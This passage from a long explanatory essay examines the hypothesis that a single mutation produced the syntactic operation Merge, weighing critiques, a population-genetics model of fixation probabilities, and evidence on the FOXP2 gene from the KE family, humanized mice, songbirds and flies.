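It is also unclear whether Merge is the only part of language that needs explaining. In a review for Inference (2017), the linguist Cedric Boeckx objected that Berwick and Chomsky had reduced language to a single unique trait. They replied in Inference's *The Siege of Paris* that they had described it as one basic property among others. Boeckx (2017) reports in *Cederic Boeckx replies to some remarks* that Norbert Hornstein, a linguist who defends Berwick and Chomsky's general approach, also allowed that language may have other distinctive properties. But every additional trait that only humans have needs an evolutionary explanation too, and may have required its own mutations.

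The evidence that other living animals lack Merge is fairly strong. Nim, a chimpanzee taught to sign, could memorise some two-sign combinations but never came close to the structure of even a simple sentence. Songbirds learn elaborate songs, but Bolhuis and colleagues find no evidence that the songs have nested phrases. The evidence is weaker for extinct human relatives. Berwick and Chomsky argue that Neanderthals lacked Merge mainly because they see no convincing evidence that Neanderthals used symbols, but archaeologists dispute that reading of the evidence.

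Berwick and Chomsky support the all-or-nothing premise by arguing against an earlier language with only short sentences. They say that going from seven-word sentences to sentences of unlimited length would take the same procedure as starting from nothing, so "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". The biologist Richard Dawkins, whom Martins and Boeckx quote, agreed that there is no such thing as half-recursion and thought a single large mutation not totally implausible.

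Bolhuis and colleagues put the origin of language at 70,000–100,000 years ago and describe it as a "single, rapid, emergent event". They conclude that there was not enough time for large-scale evolutionary change, though they admit that this can only be suggestive until somebody can connect particular genetic changes to particular traits. In *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky allow a longer window of 5,000–6,000 generations, from the first anatomically modern humans some 200,000 years ago to some time before the main dispersal from Africa. An allele with a selection coefficient of 0.05 can go from one copy to fixation in roughly 400 generations, so a dozen such alleles could have spread one after another in that time, and more if they spread at the same time.

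### A gap in a ring of nerve fibres

Berwick and Chomsky propose a candidate for the small change. In adults, bundles of nerve fibres form a ring between part of the temporal lobe, where they suppose the brain stores words, and Broca's area, further forward, where they suppose Merge takes place. In newborns, one of the connections to Broca's area still lacks its insulating sheath. It matures at about age two or three, around when children master syntax. In macaques, two of the bundles come close to each other but leave a gap, and Berwick and Chomsky report the same for chimpanzees. They suggest that a mutation in a growth factor for one of the bundles could have closed the gap.

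They call this speculative, since nobody knows how the brain carries out Merge. The findings in children and monkeys are consistent with the idea that syntax needs a complete ring, but they do not show whether one mutation or fifty completed it.

*The Siege of Paris* adds an analogy from electronics to show that a slight rewiring can have a large effect. A shift register is a row of memory cells that passes data along in one direction. Some extra wiring and logic gates that let the data also move back turn it into a stack, which returns the most recently stored item first. With a stack, a system can set aside an unfinished phrase, process a phrase inside it and then return to the first. Berwick and Chomsky call the example entirely notional, because nobody knows whether brains contain anything like a shift register.

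### Language as an instrument of thought

If Merge arose in one child and was useful only for communication, the child would have gained nothing from it, because nobody else could have understood the new structures. The single-mutant hypothesis would then have trouble explaining how the allele spread. Vyshedskiy addressed a similar problem by proposing that two children had the mutation. Berwick and Chomsky argue instead that language began as an instrument of thought. A lone carrier could then have planned and reasoned better without speaking, and natural selection could have favoured the allele from the first generation. On their account, speech came later, once Merge had spread through a small group, and might have needed little or no further genetic change.

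Berwick and Chomsky's main evidence that communication was secondary is a feature of language that makes sentences harder to understand. In "guess what John is eating", *what* has a place in the structure both at the front of the clause and after *eating*. Speakers pronounce only the first *what*, which saves them effort but leaves the listener to work out where the gap is. Berwick and Chomsky argue that when efficient computation conflicts with ease of understanding, languages always favour efficient computation. They add that sign languages have much the same structure as spoken ones, which suggests that the core of language does not depend on speech.

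They also cite experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues, in which adults watched an object being hidden in the corner of a white-walled room, then closed their eyes and turned round until they lost their bearings. They could use the shape of the room to narrow the search to two corners. If one wall was blue, they combined its color with the room's shape and went straight to the correct corner. Children who had not yet acquired language ignored the blue wall, but by the age of four or five they used it. Adults who had to repeat a passage aloud as they heard it did no better than the younger children.

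These results suggest that language helps people combine different kinds of information, although repeating a passage may simply have overloaded the adults' memory. They provide little evidence about why language first evolved. A trait can also evolve for communication without being ideal for it, just as a low larynx may have evolved for speech despite the danger of choking.

### The dispute over half-Merge

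Martins and Boeckx accept, for the sake of argument, that nobody can have half of Merge, but they deny that one mutation must therefore have produced it. They call that inference the "no half-Merge fallacy". They draw on the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a mind computes from the procedure it follows and from how the brain physically carries it out. Forming a set is a simple computation, but it may still take many genes and neural circuits to do it. They point out that, by Berwick and Chomsky's reasoning, one could credit counting or walking on two legs to a single mutation just because the intermediate stages are hard to imagine. They know of no new behaviour in any species that arose from one mutation.

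Martins and Boeckx also describe how Merge might have evolved in two steps. External Merge might have come first and allowed one pair of related words to sit inside another. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the pair *dog* and *chased* sits inside the pair *cat* and *escaped*. Internal Merge might have followed thousands of years later and allowed the links between words to cross, as they do in some Swiss German sentences. Crossing links take more memory to process. Martins and Boeckx argue only that the formal properties of Merge do not rule out two steps, not that there were exactly two.

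In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) agreed that an operation's simplicity does not determine how many evolutionary steps led to it. They called the contrary view a fallacy and said they had never held it. They also agreed that many steps had preceded Merge, but they rejected the two-step route. External Merge is set formation restricted to two separate units, and Internal Merge is set formation restricted to two units where one is part of the other. Merge itself has neither restriction, so it is simpler than both, and the two-step route would still have to end with Merge appearing in one step.

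Their other objections concern the linguistics. The ranking of grammars that Martins and Boeckx used applies to strings of words in a fixed order, whereas Merge builds sets that have no order. Standard textbook analyses also use internal Merge for sentences as ordinary as "where are you going", which has no crossing links.

This reply seriously weakens the two-step route, but weakens the general objection much less. A rule can be shorter to state than a restricted version of it but harder to build. "Add any two numbers" is a shorter instruction than "add any two numbers below 100", but a machine that handles only two digits is easier to make. A procedure that works on its own results has no limit unless something adds one, as a defender of Merge could answer, but in a real brain memory adds one. Most listeners get lost in "the mouse the cat the dog chased ate was fat". The memory needed to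 keep track of unfinished phrases could have grown gradually, even if the rule itself appeared in one step.

The fibre ring could also have formed in many steps, even if Merge works only when the ring is complete. Many earlier mutations could have lengthened the fibres, each spreading because it helped with something else, before the last one closed the gap.

The two sides still disagree about the third premise, specifically whether a restricted form of Merge could have come before the full operation, and neither has direct evidence. But Berwick and Chomsky accept that a simple operation may have a complicated biological history, so the third premise, even if true, does not show that there was a single mutation. To argue for one, they have to rely on the short time available and a preference for the simplest account. Martins and Boeckx also challenge the argument from time, citing a calculation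 in which several smaller mutations are more likely than one large one.

### Words and the systems that use Merge

Berwick and Chomsky think that Merge combines word-like concepts that only humans have and that existed before Merge. They write that "no one has any idea" how these concepts originated. Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace (2017), in *A review of Robert C. Berwick and Noam Chomsky's Why Only Us*, regard this gap as a central weakness, because the account begins after one uniquely human step has already taken place.

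Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace think words began in communication. Infants share feelings with their caregivers, and then learn to attend to the same objects as them, before saying their first words. The two researchers also endorse the linguist Derek Bickerton's hypothesis about *Homo erectus*, a much earlier human species. Bickerton proposed that its members scavenged large carcasses and had to tell others about a dead animal that was out of sight. This would have favoured signs for absent things, which animal calls rarely refer to.

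Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace acknowledge that the scavenging story is speculative. But if words of any kind came before grammar, language arose in at least two stages. A single mutation might still have added grammar to an existing vocabulary, and they accept that language probably reached its final form quickly, within about the last 100,000 years. In their account, though, thought and communication developed together, because people first acquired the words they think with by talking to each other.

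Planer (2017), in *How language couldn't have evolved*, argues that even if Merge arose in one step, it doesn't determine which words to combine at a given moment. Another system has to choose words relevant to what the person is thinking about, and further systems have to use the results.

Planer imagines a simple mental mechanism that reads three items in a row. Given "Alex hits Ben", it concludes that Alex is dangerous, and given "Alex hugs Ben", that Alex is friendly. It works because the first item is always the person who acts and the second is always the action. If it suddenly received a nested structure such as {Carla, {hugged, {the, {oldest, boy}}}}, it would probably produce nonsense or nothing. A child with Merge but no system able to use its products would have thought no better than anyone else, so natural selection would not have favoured the allele.

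Berwick and Chomsky could avoid this problem by supposing that thought already had a nested structure before Merge, but they reject that idea, and accepting it would mean that Merge added much less. Planer concludes that Merge and the systems around it must have evolved together. The argument is strong, although learning might account for some of what Planer attributes to evolution. People learn to read, for example, without any brain system that evolved for reading.

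### An earlier date and a broader explanation

In *The Siege of Paris*, Berwick and Chomsky revised their date for the origin of the core of language to between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, because the San of southern Africa had separated from other populations by 125,000 years ago at the latest. They cite the linguist Riny Huybregts, who argues from the unusual clicks of San languages that people began to express language outwardly only later. The revision avoids the conflict with the population split, but it means that the engravings from Blombos Cave can no longer mark the arrival of Merge. Without them, there is little reason to think that Merge had to evolve quickly.

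Miyagawa and colleagues used the same split to argue that the capacity for language existed by 135,000 years ago. They take no side on whether it arose suddenly or gradually, but they call later dates highly implausible, giving Klein's and one that Chomsky proposed in 2005 as examples.

In November 2025, Arnon, Carmel and colleagues made a broader challenge in *What enables human language?*, describing explanations that rely on one factor, such as a single mutation, as "untenable in light of modern biology". They divide language into several capacities, including the ability to learn new sounds, the ability to organise signals into structures and the urge to share information. Each has its own history, in some cases going back hundreds of thousands or even millions of years. Culture then builds on these capacities. No child develops a fully structured language alone, and new sign languages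 become more systematic as people use them and pass them on.

Much of this is compatible with *Why Only Us*, which also treats the ability to learn sounds as far older than Merge. The evidence from new sign languages is hard to apply to the origin of Merge, because the people who create them already have modern brains. But it weakens the assumption that grammatical structure must come ready-made from a genetic change. It also suggests how biology and culture could have developed together. As signals became more complex, selection would have favoured people who learned them easily, and those people would then have made the signals more complex still.

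### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about Merge often mix separate claims about computation, behaviour and genes. Linguists can test whether Merge is indivisible as a computation by looking for a simpler operation that accounts for the same sentences, and they could settle the question without knowing when people first spoke.

The African archaeological record does not show a single sudden change in behaviour. Even if Merge is indivisible, its appearance need not have caused one. On Berwick and Chomsky's revised dates, people may have had Merge for 100,000 years or more before they left the symbolic objects that Berwick and Chomsky once used to date it.

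Neither of the other claims implies that Merge had a single genetic cause. Support for a single cause would have to come from genomes, or from a calculation showing that one large mutation was more likely to reach fixation than several small ones.

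## How likely it is that one large mutation did the work

Berwick and Chomsky's argument from time amounts to the claim that, in so short a window, one large mutation is more likely to have reached everyone than several smaller ones. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) tested this claim mathematically in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*. All four researchers, including Boeckx, have doubts about the theory's premises, but they accept them all for the calculation.

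They therefore suppose that the mutation for Merge, the operation that joins words into nested sets, arose in one person within a window of about 100,000 years. The effective population was at most 10,000–15,000. On this theory a person either has Merge or does not, so one copy of the allele was enough. The mutation improved private thought, so it helped its carrier even if nobody else had it.

De Boer and colleagues also suppose that the gain was enormous, allowing a selection coefficient, *s*, as high as 1. At that value, carriers leave on average twice as many surviving children as other people. They stop there because prehistoric parents could raise only so many children, however clever they were. For comparison, *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* estimates an *s* of 0.025 for the northern European allele that lets adults digest milk, with a plausible range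 of 0.003–0.19.

The probability that one large mutation caused the jump in human capability is the chance that such a beneficial mutation arises multiplied by the chance that it then reaches fixation.

### The chance of reaching fixation

To calculate the risk that chance removes a useful new allele, de Boer and colleagues treat the allele's share of the population as a quantity that selection pushes upwards while chance moves it up or down. If the share starts at *p*₀ in a population of *N* people, the probability of fixation is

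P = [1 − exp(−4*N**p*₀*s*/(2 + *s*))] / [1 − exp(−4*N**s*/(2 + *s*))]

where exp(x) means e to the power x. A new allele is one copy among 2*N*, so *p*₀ is 1/(2*N*), and *N* cancels out of the top line. The bottom line is almost exactly 1 unless the population is tiny or the benefit is minute. That leaves

P ≈ 1 − exp(−2*s*/(2 + *s*))

For *s* = 1 this comes to about 0.49, for *s* = 0.1 about 0.09, and for *s* = 0.01 about 0.01. Population size hardly matters because the main risk is that the mutation disappears early, while only a handful of people carry it, and that risk is much the same among 15,000 people as among 1,500.

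Textbooks often put the chance at about 2*s* for small benefits, twice what this formula gives. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the usual rule as 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring. That variance is about 2 in De Boer and colleagues' equations and about 1 in the simplest textbook model. The factor of two does not affect what follows.

A large mutation also spreads quickly. With *s* = 1 the number of copies roughly doubles each generation at first, so the allele could become common within a few hundred years. An allele with almost no benefit, if it reaches fixation at all, takes about 4*N* generations, which is some 170,000 years in a population of 1,500.

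De Boer and colleagues conclude that neither the probability of fixation nor the time it takes is an obstacle to the single-mutant hypothesis. (It would be different if people needed two copies of the allele to have Merge. Hardly anyone would have two copies at first, so the allele would have to become fairly common by chance before selection could favour it.)

### The chance of arising

The obstacle is that such a mutation would rarely occur. De Boer and colleagues rely on an argument by the evolutionary biologist Allen Orr. Living things are already well adapted, so few of the possible mutations improve them, and those few lie at the extreme upper end of the range of fitness effects. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, shows that the upper ends of many common distributions have the same exponential shape. The chance that a beneficial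 mutation has a benefit of at least *s* is therefore exp(−α*s*), and the average benefit is 1/α.

To estimate α, De Boer and colleagues needed measurements of beneficial mutations as they arise, before selection has removed most of the weaker ones. Such data exist only for organisms that evolve very fast. They used *The Distribution of Fitness Effects Caused by Single-Nucleotide Substitutions* (2004), which reports how 91 versions of an animal virus, each with a single changed genetic letter, fared in competition. Fitting the exponential to the beneficial mutations gave an α of 53 by one method and 37 by another. They chose 30 to avoid biasing the result against large mutations.

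With α = 30, every extra 0.1 of benefit makes a mutation about 20 times rarer. Going from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1 takes ten such increases, so a mutation with *s* = 1 is about 20¹⁰, or 10¹³, times rarer than one with no benefit.

| Benefit, *s* | Share of beneficial mutations at least this large | Chance of fixation at this size | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 0.45% |
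| 0.3 | 0.01% | 23% | 0.003% |
| 1 | about 10⁻¹³ | 49% | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The products are slightly too low, since mutations above each threshold are more likely to reach fixation than those exactly at it. Even so, the product for *s* = 1 is about 100 billion times smaller than the product for *s* = 0.1. A mutation with *s* = 1 is about five times as likely to reach fixation, but it is far rarer.

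### One step against several

Whether ten steps of 0.1 are more likely than one step of 1 depends on how many beneficial mutations each route needs. New mutations keep arising, so when chance removes a small useful one, another with a similar effect will probably turn up later. Multiplying 0.45% by itself ten times gives a number far smaller than 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, but that would be the right comparison only if people had had one attempt at each step.

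De Boer and colleagues simulated the stepwise route in a population of 1,500, about the size of a language group among recent hunter-gatherers. They drew beneficial mutations at random, counting only those that arose and reached fixation, until the benefits added up to 1. A single step was almost never enough. Nearly every run included at least one step with a benefit between 0.1 and 0.4, because mutations of that size arise often enough and have a fair chance of spreading. The number of steps was generally not very large.

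Their formulas imply about 16 steps, averaging about 0.06 each, with roughly one in 32 new beneficial mutations reaching fixation. The stepwise route would therefore need about 500 beneficial mutations, while the single leap would need about 20 trillion.

The simulation leaves out how often beneficial mutations arise, so it does not show directly that 100,000 years was long enough. At the mutation rate estimated from the 45,000-year-old Siberian man, each child has about 90 new mutations, so a population of 10,000 would produce roughly three billion over 100,000 years. Only one in six million of these would have to improve language to give 500 such mutations, though nobody knows whether that many did. Even if all three billion had been beneficial, the chance that one with *s* = 1 or more arose and reached fixation would be about 1 in 7,000. A shortage of time is therefore a bigger problem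 for one large mutation than for many small ones.

Several small mutations can also spread at once, each taking about 10,000 years to reach fixation if the selection coefficient *s* is 0.06 and the population is 10,000. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, a study of 15,836 people, found that strong selection had changed the frequency of many hundreds of alleles there in the last ten thousand years. Human populations can therefore respond to selection on many alleles together. Most of that period came after the start of farming, however, so the study does not show how fast alleles changed in Africa 150,000 years ago.

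The fact that only one species has language does not favour a single mutation over a long series of steps. A defender of the single mutation might argue that we should expect such a rare trait to come from an extremely improbable event, but a long series of steps, each depending on unusual circumstances, could also be rare enough to have happened only once.

### How far to trust the exponential

The figure of 10⁻¹³ depends on fitting a curve to a small set of virus mutations, whose benefits averaged a few per cent, and extending it to a benefit of 100%. The curve may not keep its shape over that range, because extreme value theory allows two kinds of tail besides the exponential. A truncated tail stops at some maximum benefit, while a heavy tail makes very large benefits much less rare.

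Rokyta, Beisel and colleagues (2008), in *Beneficial Fitness Effects Are Not Exponential for Two Viruses*, measured nine beneficial mutations in one virus that infects bacteria and 16 in another. For both viruses, a distribution with an upper limit on the benefit fitted the data better than an exponential, which has no limit. Small benefits were not clearly more common than large ones. If the benefits of human mutations are limited in the same way, a benefit of *s* = 1 might be impossible.

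Schenk, Szendro and colleagues (2012) found the opposite in *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme*. They made random changes to a bacterial enzyme and identified 48 mutations that improved resistance to an antibiotic. Most helped a little, but the best one raised the dose the bacteria could tolerate about 27-fold. The researchers rejected an exponential distribution of effects in favour of a heavy-tailed one, even when they left out the best mutation.

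A single formula covers all three shapes. It gives the chance of a benefit of at least *s* as (1 + κ*s*/τ)^(−1/κ), where τ sets the scale and κ the shape. A negative κ gives a truncated tail, a positive κ gives a heavy one, and as κ approaches zero the formula becomes the exponential. Schenk and colleagues' estimates of κ for resistance were mostly between 0.5 and 1. If κ is 0.5 and τ is 1/60, the average benefit is still 1/30, and the chance that a beneficial mutation has an *s* of at least 1 is 31⁻², or about 1 in 1,000. That is about ten billion times the chance under an exponential with the same average.

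There is some reason to think the exponential distribution fits early humans better than it fits bacteria exposed to a drug. *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* explains that when an organism is doing badly, a larger share of mutations will help it. Beneficial mutations then no longer come only from the extreme end of the range, and Orr's argument may not apply. Early humans were presumably not as badly off as a bacterium in an antibiotic. But nobody has measured how the benefits of new mutations are distributed in humans, and the enzyme example shows how much depends on that distribution.

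De Boer and colleagues write that a single mutation is "ruled out in probabilistic terms", which is more definite than their evidence supports. The evidence does support their more modest conclusion that evolutionary theory gives no independent reason to prefer one mutation to several. Berwick and Chomsky needed such a reason. Even a heavy-tailed distribution of benefits would not provide one, because smaller benefits would still be more common than very large ones.

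### Benefits that depend on other people

The 49% chance of fixation for *s* = 1 applies only if the first carrier gets the full benefit even when there are no other carriers. If the benefit came only from communicating with other carriers, it would grow as the allele became more common, which geneticists call positive frequency dependence. In that case, the allele could at first spread only by luck.

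De Boer and colleagues found that an allele is much less likely to reach fixation if its benefit depends on how many other people have it. If the benefit is proportional to the allele's share of the population and reaches *s* = 1 when everybody has it, their equations give a chance of fixation of roughly 1/√(π*N*), or about 1.5% for 1,500 people. This is why Berwick and Chomsky's claim that language began as an instrument of thought matters so much to their case.

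The same handicap applies to small mutations. For a step that reaches an *s* of only 0.1 once everyone shares it, the chance of fixation falls from about 9% to about 0.5%. De Boer and colleagues accept that some steps may have been of this kind, but their simulation leaves out the handicap, so it may make the stepwise route look somewhat easier than it was. A factor of 20 is still small compared with the difference in how often large and small mutations arise, at least if the tail is exponential. The handicap may also have been weaker for both kinds of mutation because people talk most to close relatives, and about half of a carrier's brothers and sisters would have had the allele too.

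### Reproductive advantage and capability

The stepwise route also assumes that each step could bring part of the benefit of language. De Boer and colleagues add up small, independent gains, so their calculation cannot show whether part of Merge would have been useful.

A more serious limit is that *s* measures surviving children, not capability. De Boer and colleagues chose values of up to 1 because they took the hypothesis to require a huge reproductive advantage. But a mutation could be decisive for what people eventually achieved without greatly increasing the number of children its first carriers raised. Someone who could form nested thoughts 200,000 years ago but had few words to put in them might have hunted or planned only slightly better than their neighbours. The larger effects might have come much later, after people had accumulated words and skills.

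The calculation does not make such a mutation especially unlikely. About 5% of beneficial mutations have an *s* of at least 0.1, and more than half have an *s* of at least 0.02. Even with an *s* of 0.02, an allele that survived its first generations would reach fixation in a population of 10,000 in about 29,000 years, well within the window that Berwick and Chomsky allow. The result therefore counts against a single mutation that enormously increased reproduction, but not against all single mutations that might have had a large effect.

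If *s* is lowered so that the mutation for Merge is of ordinary size, however, many others of the same size could have reached fixation in the same period, and there is no longer any reason to think that it acted alone. A small reproductive advantage also fits less well with the idea that the mutation transformed its carriers at once.

Berwick and Chomsky do not seem to have published a reply to the model. The closest thing is their answer to Martins and Boeckx, which appeared two months before it. There they acknowledge that neither side has made an explicit proposal about the many steps that both think came before Merge. Their answer and de Boer and colleagues' calculation would both be consistent with a long series of mutations, the last of which produced Merge and brought a modest advantage. That last mutation would have produced Merge only because of all the earlier ones.

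## What FOXP2 does in people and other animals

People looking for a mutation behind language most often name the gene FOXP2. Geneticists found it by studying the KE family, a British family in which about half the members across three generations have severe difficulty speaking. The first clinical report, in 1990, covered six of the affected members. *The importance of deep speech phenotyping for neurodevelopmental and genetic disorders* summarises its findings: their speech was unintelligible, they struggled to find words, they spoke in short sentences without grammatical endings, and their comprehension was below average.

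The disorder was inherited in the pattern expected if one faulty copy of a single gene is enough to cause it. Nudel and Newbury (2013), in *FOXP2*, describe the search for that gene. Geneticists compared DNA from 27 members of the family and narrowed the location to one region of chromosome 7. They then studied an unrelated boy with much the same speech disorder. One of his chromosomes had broken in that region, through a gene they named FOXP2. In the KE family, every affected member had one copy of this gene with an A in place of the usual G, and no unaffected member did. The geneticists published this result in 2001. Researchers have since found damage to the gene in other people with similar problems, including two siblings and their mother, who share a mutation that cuts the protein short.

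### Grammar or movement

Mueller, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences*, recount a long dispute over what is wrong with the affected members of the KE family. In 1990 the linguist Myrna Gopnik described them as "feature-blind", meaning that they could not apply the rules that mark tense, number and agreement, such as adding *-ed* to a verb or *-s* to a noun. If a single mutation had damaged grammar and little else, it would be easier to believe that a single mutation had once created it.

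Later tests did not support this. In 1998 researchers found that affected members had trouble repeating real and made-up words, and making several mouth and face movements together or in sequence. Another study compared 13 affected members with 12 unaffected relatives and 11 people who had lost fluent speech after a stroke. The affected members did worse than their relatives on the past tense of both regular and irregular verbs. English speakers have to memorise irregular forms such as *went*, so a fault confined to grammatical rules should not have affected those forms. Such a fault also would not explain why affected members struggle to coordinate their lips and tongue when they are not speaking.

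The disorder also affects more than movement. Affected members understood fewer words than either comparison group, and they understood grammar less well than their relatives. Their average IQ scores were also lower, even on the nonverbal parts of the test. *Assessing the effects of common variation in the FOXP2 gene* notes that damage to FOXP2 affects written language too. In brain scans, Broca's area and the putamen were less active than normal even when affected members silently thought of verbs. The putamen is part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement and form habits. Another part of the striatum, the caudate nucleus, was smaller on average in affected members.

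One hypothesis for these findings is that trouble planning and carrying out speech movements comes first, and problems with producing language follow as the child grows up. This fits fairly well with evidence from people outside the KE family who have a damaged copy of FOXP2. According to Mueller and colleagues, they all seem to have a motor speech disorder, while language problems are common and wider cognitive problems vary more. However, the mutation is present from conception and could affect several brain systems separately, so it may harm language directly as well as through speech.

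### A protein that controls other genes

FOXP2 codes for a transcription factor, a protein that attaches to DNA and changes how active other genes are. It reduces the activity of most of the genes on which researchers have measured its effect. Nudel and Newbury describe a study of human fetal tissue that identified 175 of the protein's target genes in the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. The study also found 144 in part of the frontal cortex and 192 in the lung. The lists overlap only partly, so the protein's role differs somewhat between tissues.

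FOXP2 is active in the human brain by the 44th day of gestation, and later in regions including the striatum, thalamus and cerebellum. In developing mice it is also active in the lungs, gut, heart and blood vessels. Because it has so many uses, it is hardly a gene for language in the sense early headlines suggested.

The KE mutation changes one amino acid, or building block of the protein, at position 553, in the part that binds DNA. The altered protein does not work properly. Affected people still have one working copy of the gene, which seems to be essential. Oswald, Klöble and colleagues (2017) point out in *The FOXP2-Driven Network in Developmental Disorders and Neurodegeneration* that every documented patient has a mutation in only one copy, and that mice with no working copy die soon after birth.

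### The two human changes

The human FOXP2 protein has 715 amino acids and differs from the chimpanzee protein at two of them, apart from small differences in the length of a repetitive stretch. Humans have asparagine instead of threonine at position 303, and serine instead of asparagine at position 325. Both changes happened on the human line. Two changes are a lot for this protein, because only one such difference separates chimpanzees from mice, even though their ancestors split far earlier. Some geneticists therefore suspected that natural selection had favoured the human changes, though Neanderthals and Denisovans had them too.

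The change at 325 is not unique to humans. Li, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Accelerated FoxP2 Evolution in Echolocating Bats*, found it in both of the carnivores they sequenced and in a large group of echolocating bats. It must have arisen independently in these lineages, none of which acquired language. They did not find the change at 303 in any nonhuman species they examined.

Li and colleagues also looked for a change shared by animals that learn their calls by listening, a group that includes humans, songbirds, some bats, whales and dolphins, and elephants. They found none, after sampling 42 bat species and 18 species of whales and dolphins. They did find that FOXP2 varies more among bats than among other mammals. They counted 44 amino acid changes among 13 bat species, compared with 20 among 22 other mammals. Li and colleagues suggest that this variation may be related to echolocation,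 which requires bats to rapidly adjust their calls and flight to echoes. Rapid change in FOXP2 is therefore not in itself a sign of language.

### Mice with the human version

To find out what the two changes do, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig edited the mouse's own Foxp2 gene to include both. The mouse protein is a reasonable stand-in for the ancestral one because it is so similar to the chimpanzee protein. Enard, Gehre and colleagues described the edited mice in 2009 in *A Humanized Version of Foxp2 Affects Cortico-Basal Ganglia Circuits in Mice*.

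The edited mice were healthy. Charles (2026), in *A single gene called FOXP2 differs by just two amino acids*, reports that the vast majority of the team's roughly 300 tests showed no difference. But the edited mice explored less and had less dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and learning, in all five brain regions measured. Nerve cells that the team took from the striatum and grew in a dish had branches about 80% longer than normal.

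The team also recorded the ultrasonic calls that pups make when alone. The 32 edited pups called as often as the 39 ordinary ones, but their most common calls were slightly lower and flatter in pitch. According to *Ultrasonic vocalizations in mouse models for speech and socio-cognitive disorders*, the calls did not differ in length or timing, and both groups could make every type of call. In 2015 some of the same researchers recorded 68 adult males and found no change in their calls, even in pitch.

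The effects on the brain were limited to certain circuits. Reimers-Kipping, Hevers and colleagues (2011), in *Humanized Foxp2 Specifically Affects Cortico-Basal Ganglia Circuits*, measured the branches of 289 nerve cells. In the striatum, the thalamus and a deep layer of the motor cortex, the branches of cells that normally make the protein were 25–50% longer in edited mice. These regions form circuits that help animals learn sequences of actions. In the cerebellum, about 70% of the cells of the type they studied also make the protein, but their branches were not longer than normal.

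Reimers-Kipping and colleagues then gave cells in the striatum rapid bursts of electrical stimulation. These cells respond more weakly afterwards, an effect called long-term depression, which plays a part in learning. The response settled at 88% of its original strength in ordinary mice and at 68% in edited mice. These percentages are rough because the researchers recorded only seven cells from each group, but they had seen the same difference in 2009.

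Scientific American's *'Language Gene' Speeds Learning* reported early work in which edited mice learned a maze faster than ordinary mice. The mice had to turn left or right to reach water, using a visual cue and the texture of the floor. Edited mice chose correctly 70% of the time after eight days, while ordinary mice took 12 days to do as well.

*Humanized Foxp2 accelerates learning by enhancing transitions from declarative to procedural performance* (Schreiweis, Bornschein and colleagues, 2014) traced this advantage to the interaction between two kinds of learning. A mouse can remember where the food is or develop a habit of making a particular turn. Animals usually rely on memory of the location early in training and on habit later. According to MIT News' *Neuroscientists identify key role of language gene*, the researchers used a cross-shaped maze to test each kind of learning alone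 and then both together. The edited mice learned faster than ordinary mice only when they had to turn a remembered fact into a routine, and did no better when one kind of learning was enough.

Similarly, a child learning to talk says each new word with deliberate effort at first and automatically after practice. Brembs (2014), in *humanized foxp2 and the timing of habits*, suggests that the human version might have helped infants master speech movements sooner and so tell their parents more precisely what they needed. Brembs, a neurobiologist who did not take part in the study, calls such ideas "just so stories" for now.

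### Which change matters, and how good the mouse model is

The 2009 mice had both human changes, so nobody could tell which was responsible. *Functional dissection of two amino acid substitutions unique to the human FOXP2* (Bornschein, Zeberg and colleagues, 2023) describes one line of mice with only the change at 303 and another with only the change at 325. The change at 303 strengthened long-term depression in the striatum about as much as both changes together, while the change at 325 had no detectable effect. The researchers made only eight recordings from the first line and 12 from the second, and they did not test learning or calls. Still, the result fits the evidence from other species, in which the change at 325 has arisen several times and the one at 303 has not.

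All these experiments used mice made by the same group, so it would be valuable to confirm the results in mice made elsewhere. The edited mice also may not show what happened in human ancestors. Brembs notes that only the protein was human. The mice kept their own regulatory DNA, so they made the protein when and where mice normally do. Oswald and colleagues doubt that a protein combining mouse and human features ever existed in a human ancestor.

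Oswald and colleagues put the complete FOXP2 coding sequences from a human, a chimpanzee, a rhesus monkey and a marmoset into human tumour cells that resemble nerve cells. They identified 40 genes whose activity was different with the human version. The human protein therefore seems to behave differently in human cells, but this is far from showing that the difference matters for speech.

### Animals with less working FOXP2

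Experiments that damage the gene have produced clearer results than those that humanise it. *Impaired Synaptic Plasticity and Motor Learning in Mice with a Point Mutation* (2008) describes mice with one copy of the KE mutation. They learned rapid motor skills less well than other mice, and one part of their striatum showed no long-term depression. *A Foxp2 Mutation Implicated in Human Speech Deficits Alters Sequencing*, a later paper, reports that adult male mice with a mutation found in people with speech problems arranged their calls in different sequences from other males.

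Songbirds are a closer parallel to humans than mice are, because they learn their songs by imitation. Zebra finches do this using a part of the striatum called Area X, where the gene appears to become more active while songbirds are learning. When researchers reduced the gene's activity there in 2007, the finches copied songs incompletely and inaccurately, much as affected members of the KE family have trouble repeating a word they have just heard.

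The gene's role in learning movements may be older still. *Drosophila FoxP Mutants Are Deficient in Operant Self-Learning* (Mendoza, Colomb and colleagues, 2014) reports that fruit flies with a disrupted version of the related gene were worse at a form of motor learning in which an animal learns from the results of its own behaviour. If the gene has had this role since the common ancestor of flies and humans, speech draws on a system that is hundreds of millions of years old.

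### Whether the gene that speech needs also created it

People cannot speak properly when FOXP2 is damaged, and the human version of the gene differs from the chimpanzee version. These two facts do not show that the difference gave humans speech, as popular accounts often conclude. A gene can be necessary for speech without being the part that changed when speech evolved. Similarly, a car cannot go anywhere without wheels, but carts had wheels thousands of years before anyone built a car, and the new part was the engine.

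The KE family is a poor guide to what changed in human evolution. Their mutation, at position 553, disables the protein, whereas the two human changes are at positions 303 and 325, outside the part that binds DNA. Affected members have one normal human copy of the gene and one broken copy, while a chimpanzee has two working copies of its own version.

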